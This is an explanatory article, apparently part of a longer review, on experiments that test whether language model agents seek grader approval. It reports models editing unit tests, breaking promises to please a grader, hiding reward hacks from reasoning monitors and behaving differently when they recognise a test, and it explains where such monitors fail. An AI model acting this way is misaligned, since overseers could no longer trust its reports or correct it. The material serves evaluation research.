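Most of the agents in these experiments learned a single game or task from scratch, so the failures on HackAtari are weak evidence about a general-purpose model that has encountered many kinds of game and can read a description of a new one. Broad training should help when it includes cases that separate the intended object from its stand-in, as randomly placing 2 percent of the coins did. Other kinds of variety may not help, as the results from training on 100,000 CoinRun levels suggest.

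Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should test language model agents in the same way, by changing their surroundings and studying how their actions change. They imagine two negotiators who get the same discount for a client, one by finding common interests and the other by making threats. A score based on the discount would be the same for both. Cherep and colleagues base their argument on earlier experiments, including the oscillators, rather than on new tests of language models. They also argue that this kind of testing is least developed for language model agents, which have the broadest range of possible actions and tasks.

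## Tests on language model agents that change the grader, the evidence or the task

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader scores each answer or piece of code, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be another model or a program that runs unit tests, which are short checks of whether code works. Suppose one model does what its developers want, while another does whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. The two act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

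The grader's approval is then a stand-in for the developers' intentions, as the end of the level was for the coin in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in a few CoinRun training levels helped because the reward moved with the coin. A similar change may not work here because the reward always depends on the grader's approval. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve therefore does well in every training environment.

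### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Their term "grader" also covers programs that score tests or monitor models in use.

A model can cheat without being reward-seeking. For example, training might leave a model with a habit of marking difficult unit tests to be skipped, which might persist whatever the model learned about its grader. Whether a model is reward-seeking therefore depends on what it tracks. The definition leaves open whether approval is the model's final goal or a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

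The researchers test whether a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader by changing those beliefs. They train the model further on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and textbook pages that present the grader's preference as a fact. They do this rather than state the preference in the prompt because the model might disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, never how AI models respond, so that the model can't just imitate a response it has read about.

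An early version of the method failed because it changed beliefs about only one authority at a time. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. A model whose goal is to help users could likewise adopt the grader's preference because it assumes users share that preference.

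The final method puts the grader's preferences in conflict with the users'. Researchers give one copy of the model text in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. They give a second copy text with the preferences reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions.

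A simple model shows what this comparison measures. Let b be the model's usual rate of comprehensions, g the amount by which the grader's preference shifts the rate, and u the amount by which the users' preference shifts it. Then

rate when the grader prefers comprehensions = b + g − u

rate when users prefer comprehensions = b − g + u

gap = 2(g − u).

The usual rate cancels, and a positive gap means that the grader has more influence than the users. A gap of zero could mean either that the model ignores both or that it follows both equally. Because rates can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, the researchers often convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting.

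They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favored the authority that the version had been trained to please. On three other kinds of task, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favored the grader. That is plausible, and the extra training did move the model toward users. Still, the result suggests that the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at showing which authority it follows most.

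### Results from OpenAI's o3 and from models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run that produced versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main kinds of task and mixed on the other two. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

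Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had read the reverse. The table shows these results and those of two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the unit tests.

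| Model | Behavior | Gap toward the grader, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | breaking the promise | 16 (40% against 24%) |
| o3, late checkpoint | breaking the promise | 78 (87% against 9%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | using comprehensions | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | using comprehensions | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | using comprehensions | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | using comprehensions | 15 |

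The 87 percent is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it much less honest. But learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped it from breaking promises. A developer who saw only the honest copy might have thought that training had made the model value its promises.

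The late checkpoint might have a larger gap only because it learned more from the documents. The small gaps between other authorities don't rule this out, since a model that gives users and leadership equal weight would show no gap however well it learned. But the early checkpoint also responded to the documents. Both sets reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty, but which behavior the grader rewarded made less difference. The researchers also checked for better learning and several other explanations, and found that none adequately explained the trend.

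The models trained to cheat had learned to edit unit tests, which the synthetic documents never mentioned, but they also became more responsive to the grader's supposed taste in coding style. This suggests that they had learned a general tendency to please the grader as well as a specific trick. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that may be less influenced by preferences attributed to OpenAI. Before seeing such a comparison, Redwood had also reported that the training seemed to have affected Kimi less.

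A small gap could mean either that the model's behavior doesn't depend on the grader or that the new belief did not take hold. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and models sometimes failed to recall the new information during complicated tasks. The tester therefore needs separate evidence that the belief took hold.

The method also produces a new model, but the conclusions are about the original. The extra training might have changed more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the two models broadly on unrelated tasks. Their evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming problems.

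The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues high scores for their own sake from one that pursues them to protect a longer-term goal. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that recent incidents came from models with persistent secret plans, but warns that such a model could look identical to one that games a test. Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting the link between a means and its end might help. A tester could try to convince a model that its score will have no further consequences, and see whether it still pursues a high score.

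### Testing whether success depended on a leaked answer

Changing the evidence an agent can find is another way to learn why it succeeds. An agent that searches the web during a benchmark may find the benchmark's answers. An answer in the agent's log shows that the agent saw it, but the agent might have answered correctly without it.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, run each question under three matched conditions:

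- *CLEAN:* the agent has only the information that the benchmark meant to provide.
- *GOLD:* one of the available sources also states the correct answer.
- *SHAM:* the same source states a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

For one question, the agent had to name the screenwriter of Alain Resnais's second film. In the CLEAN condition, it gave three wrong names. In GOLD, it read that the writer was Alain Robbe-Grillet and answered correctly. In SHAM, it repeated the wrong name from the source.

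The experiment used 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The agents attempted each question once with each of four interfaces to the sources, such as a search tool or a memory, for a total of 540 runs per condition for each model.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
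| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

GOLD minus CLEAN measures how much the score rises when the correct answer becomes available. This difference alone doesn't establish that the answer caused the rise, because an extra source might help in other ways, such as by drawing the agent's attention to the right film. SHAM has the same source and the same opportunity to read it, so GOLD and SHAM would have similar scores if the extra source were all that mattered.

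GOLD minus SHAM is not enough either, because it combines the benefit of a correct answer with the harm of a wrong one. In the table, SHAM scores are 7 to 8 points below CLEAN scores, roughly a third of the difference between GOLD and SHAM. In another version of the experiment, the sources gave the answer in a different form, such as an alternative name. Llama then scored 15.1 points higher with the correct answer than with a wrong one, but 2.0 points lower than with no added answer. An evaluator who looked only at GOLD minus SHAM would have wrongly concluded that the leak had inflated Llama's score. The low GOLD score may partly reflect strict marking that could count a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong.

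Luo and Peng also tested a detector that looks for a single source containing most of the words in both the question and the agent's answer. They measured the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a success that followed a leaked answer than to one the agent earned without the leaked answer. Guessing would score 0.5, and the detector scored between 0.93 and 0.97 in the main experiment.

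They then split the answer between two sources. For example, one source gave a code for the singer Sam Phillips, and the other said that a film was dedicated to whoever had that code. Correct answers still raised the two tested models' scores by 11.8 and 14.6 points over wrong ones, but the detector's results fell to 0.38 and 0.14, meaning it rated leaked successes as less suspicious than earned ones. This failure was partly by design, because the researchers kept only pairs in which neither source would look suspicious to the detector. The test still shows that an agent's success can depend on a leak that no single document reveals.

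Leaks can also hide real differences between agents. The larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller one in the CLEAN condition but 0.6 points lower in GOLD, and the 0.6-point gap is small enough to be chance. The smaller model had more wrong answers that could be corrected using the leak.

All three models are small and several generations old, and the questions come from one benchmark, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison also doesn't show that an agent cheated, because agents are given search tools so they can use what they find. The evaluator still has to decide which sources are legitimate.

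### Asking the model for its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Checking that reasoning for mentions of the grader or the leaked answer would take much less work than running these experiments.

Researchers can test how far to trust a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question. *Lie to Me* (2026) follows a 2025 design by Chen and colleagues, in which every hint points to the same wrong answer. The hints include a statement attributing the answer to a Stanford professor, a statement that the model chose it in an earlier conversation, and what looks like the question's hidden answer key, with that answer in it. If a model that normally answers correctly switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

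Some switches will happen by chance. Suppose that, on 100 questions with four options each, a model switches to the hinted answer 30 times and to the other two wrong answers 6 times in total. Then about 3 of the 30 switches would have happened without the hint, and the hint caused the other 27. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of the 30 cases, it omits the hint in at least 15 of those 27.

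*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts text into a model's reasoning, such as a thought that the answer should leave out Einstein, either because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name or because the model hates humans. The researchers check whether the model follows the planted reason and whether it admits to doing so. As the title indicates, the planted text affected the answers but the models did not acknowledge it. Cherep and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues, also say that a model's plausible explanations may not reflect its real reasoning.

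Højmark and colleagues tested o3 checkpoints on tasks meant to reveal reward-seeking. They found reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the model acted to please the grader without writing anything about it.

### When training acts on the evidence

Training can make written reasoning less informative. To estimate this effect, Google analyzed an existing run in which training had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model:

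| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Monitoring only the reasoning would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half, but the solutions suggested that it had increased. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical blog post, describes an earlier OpenAI experiment with a similar result. When training rewarded hacking but punished open reasoning about it, models learned to hack in ways that the monitors missed.

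Training reduced mentions of hacking, so the written record became a poorer guide to how often the model hacked. Similarly, a thermostat keeps the weather from showing in the record of room temperature. In both cases, a process corrects the variable the observer relies on, and collecting more of the same record doesn't help.

Unlike a thermostat that keeps the room warm, the training pressure on the model's reasoning reduced mentions of hacking without reducing the hacking. It worked more like a candle beside the thermostat, which keeps the sensor at the right temperature while the room gets colder. The correction also comes from the training process, between one version of the model and the next. Once training stops, the model needn't do anything to keep the mentions out of its reasoning, and restarting it from the same state would not bring them back. An evaluator has to look at something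 the pressure did not affect, such as the solutions.

*anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a news report that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful record of how it reached its answer. According to the report, nobody has yet observed this problem in OpenAI's Astra model.

### Models that recognize a test

If an agent recognizes that a probe is part of a test, it may respond to being tested rather than to the variable the probe disturbs, much as the driving policy responded to the bending trees.

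Højmark and colleagues give examples of this from versions of their experiment that stated the preferences in the prompt. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another suspected that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Both choices made the models look less reward-seeking, although the first model made its choice to please a grader.

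Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a weak way to measure whether it recognizes tests, because it can recognize one without saying so. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist criticizes Anthropic for relying on such counts when it evaluated Claude 4, released in 2025. Anthropic counted spontaneous remarks that a scenario was not real, but only in one of its evaluations, where they were rare.

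By 2026, researchers were also looking for signs of recognition in models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal patterns for tasks that were easier and harder to hack, and this difference grew during training. The 5 percent figure does not measure how often the model recognizes a safety test, because it comes from training and because a model may think about how its work will be scored without suspecting that the situation is artificial.

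Good results are harder to interpret when a model can recognize that it is being tested. In June 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a model may appear to cheat less because it has become more honest, because it expects to be caught, or because its cheating is harder to detect.

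Changing a model's beliefs through training documents avoids putting an obvious clue in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues found no clear cases of a model doubting the new beliefs in their experiments, but they warn that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs. Companies also directly assess whether models recognize that they are being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

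An evaluator can also vary the signs that an agent is being evaluated. Suppose an agent could pass a coding task by editing the unit tests. The evaluator writes two versions, one with an obviously fictional company and one that resembles real work, and keeps everything else the same. If the agent edits the unit tests in 2 percent of runs with the fictional version and 12 percent with the realistic one, its good behavior depends partly on signs that it is being evaluated. Equal rates would be less informative, because the agent might recognize both versions as evaluations or neither.

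### Behavioral tests and evidence from inside the model

Cherep and colleagues make the general case for experiments like these. Under their definition, a score fails to identify a property if two agents can get the same score but differ in that property. A behavioral test of the property then has to produce different results for agents that differ in it, even when their scores are equal.

One of their examples is a pair of customer service agents that get equally good ratings. One asks about each problem and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a full refund. A tester could make the complaints gradually more complicated and count the turns in each conversation. If the count stays the same, the agent is probably following a script. In an earlier experiment on online shopping, the researchers intercepted web pages and changed details such as prices, ratings and prompts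 that nudge the buyer. Agents responded to all of these much more strongly than people did, which a record of completed purchases would not have shown.

Their definition sets a high standard. A test that agents recognize can't meet it, because two agents that differ only when they believe nobody is watching will both pass. In practice, it is easier to show that an agent's behavior depends on a particular factor than to show that it depends on nothing else.

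Cherep and colleagues also propose using the results of behavioral tests as training signals, then testing the improved agent again on new data. Google's training run shows the risk that, once training acts on a measurement, a better result may mean only that the measurement has stopped working. New examples of the same test may therefore not be enough. If training has penalized hacking-related terms in the reasoning, for instance, the next test should examine the solutions.

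Evidence from inside the model can help because it doesn't depend on what the model writes or does in a particular test. Cherep and colleagues see studying a model's internals as complementary to their own work. A behavioral test can find a pattern, and studying the network can show what produces it, although findings about internal parts are often hard to turn into predictions about behavior in new situations.

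Finding information about graders inside a model does not show that the model uses it. The work on Claude Fable 5 also altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation seems to affect what the model does. General damage to the network could also lower the reward, and a tester could check for this by making an equally large change in an unrelated direction. A weak effect would also be hard to interpret, because other parts of the network can compensate for the change (self-repair).

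Tests of both kinds need models whose motives are already known. *anthropic has some alignment problems* mentions that Anthropic has deliberately created a reward-seeking version of Claude. Researchers could give such a model and an ordinary one to testers who don't know which is which, and compare how reliably behavioral tests, internal evidence, and the two together identify the reward-seeker.
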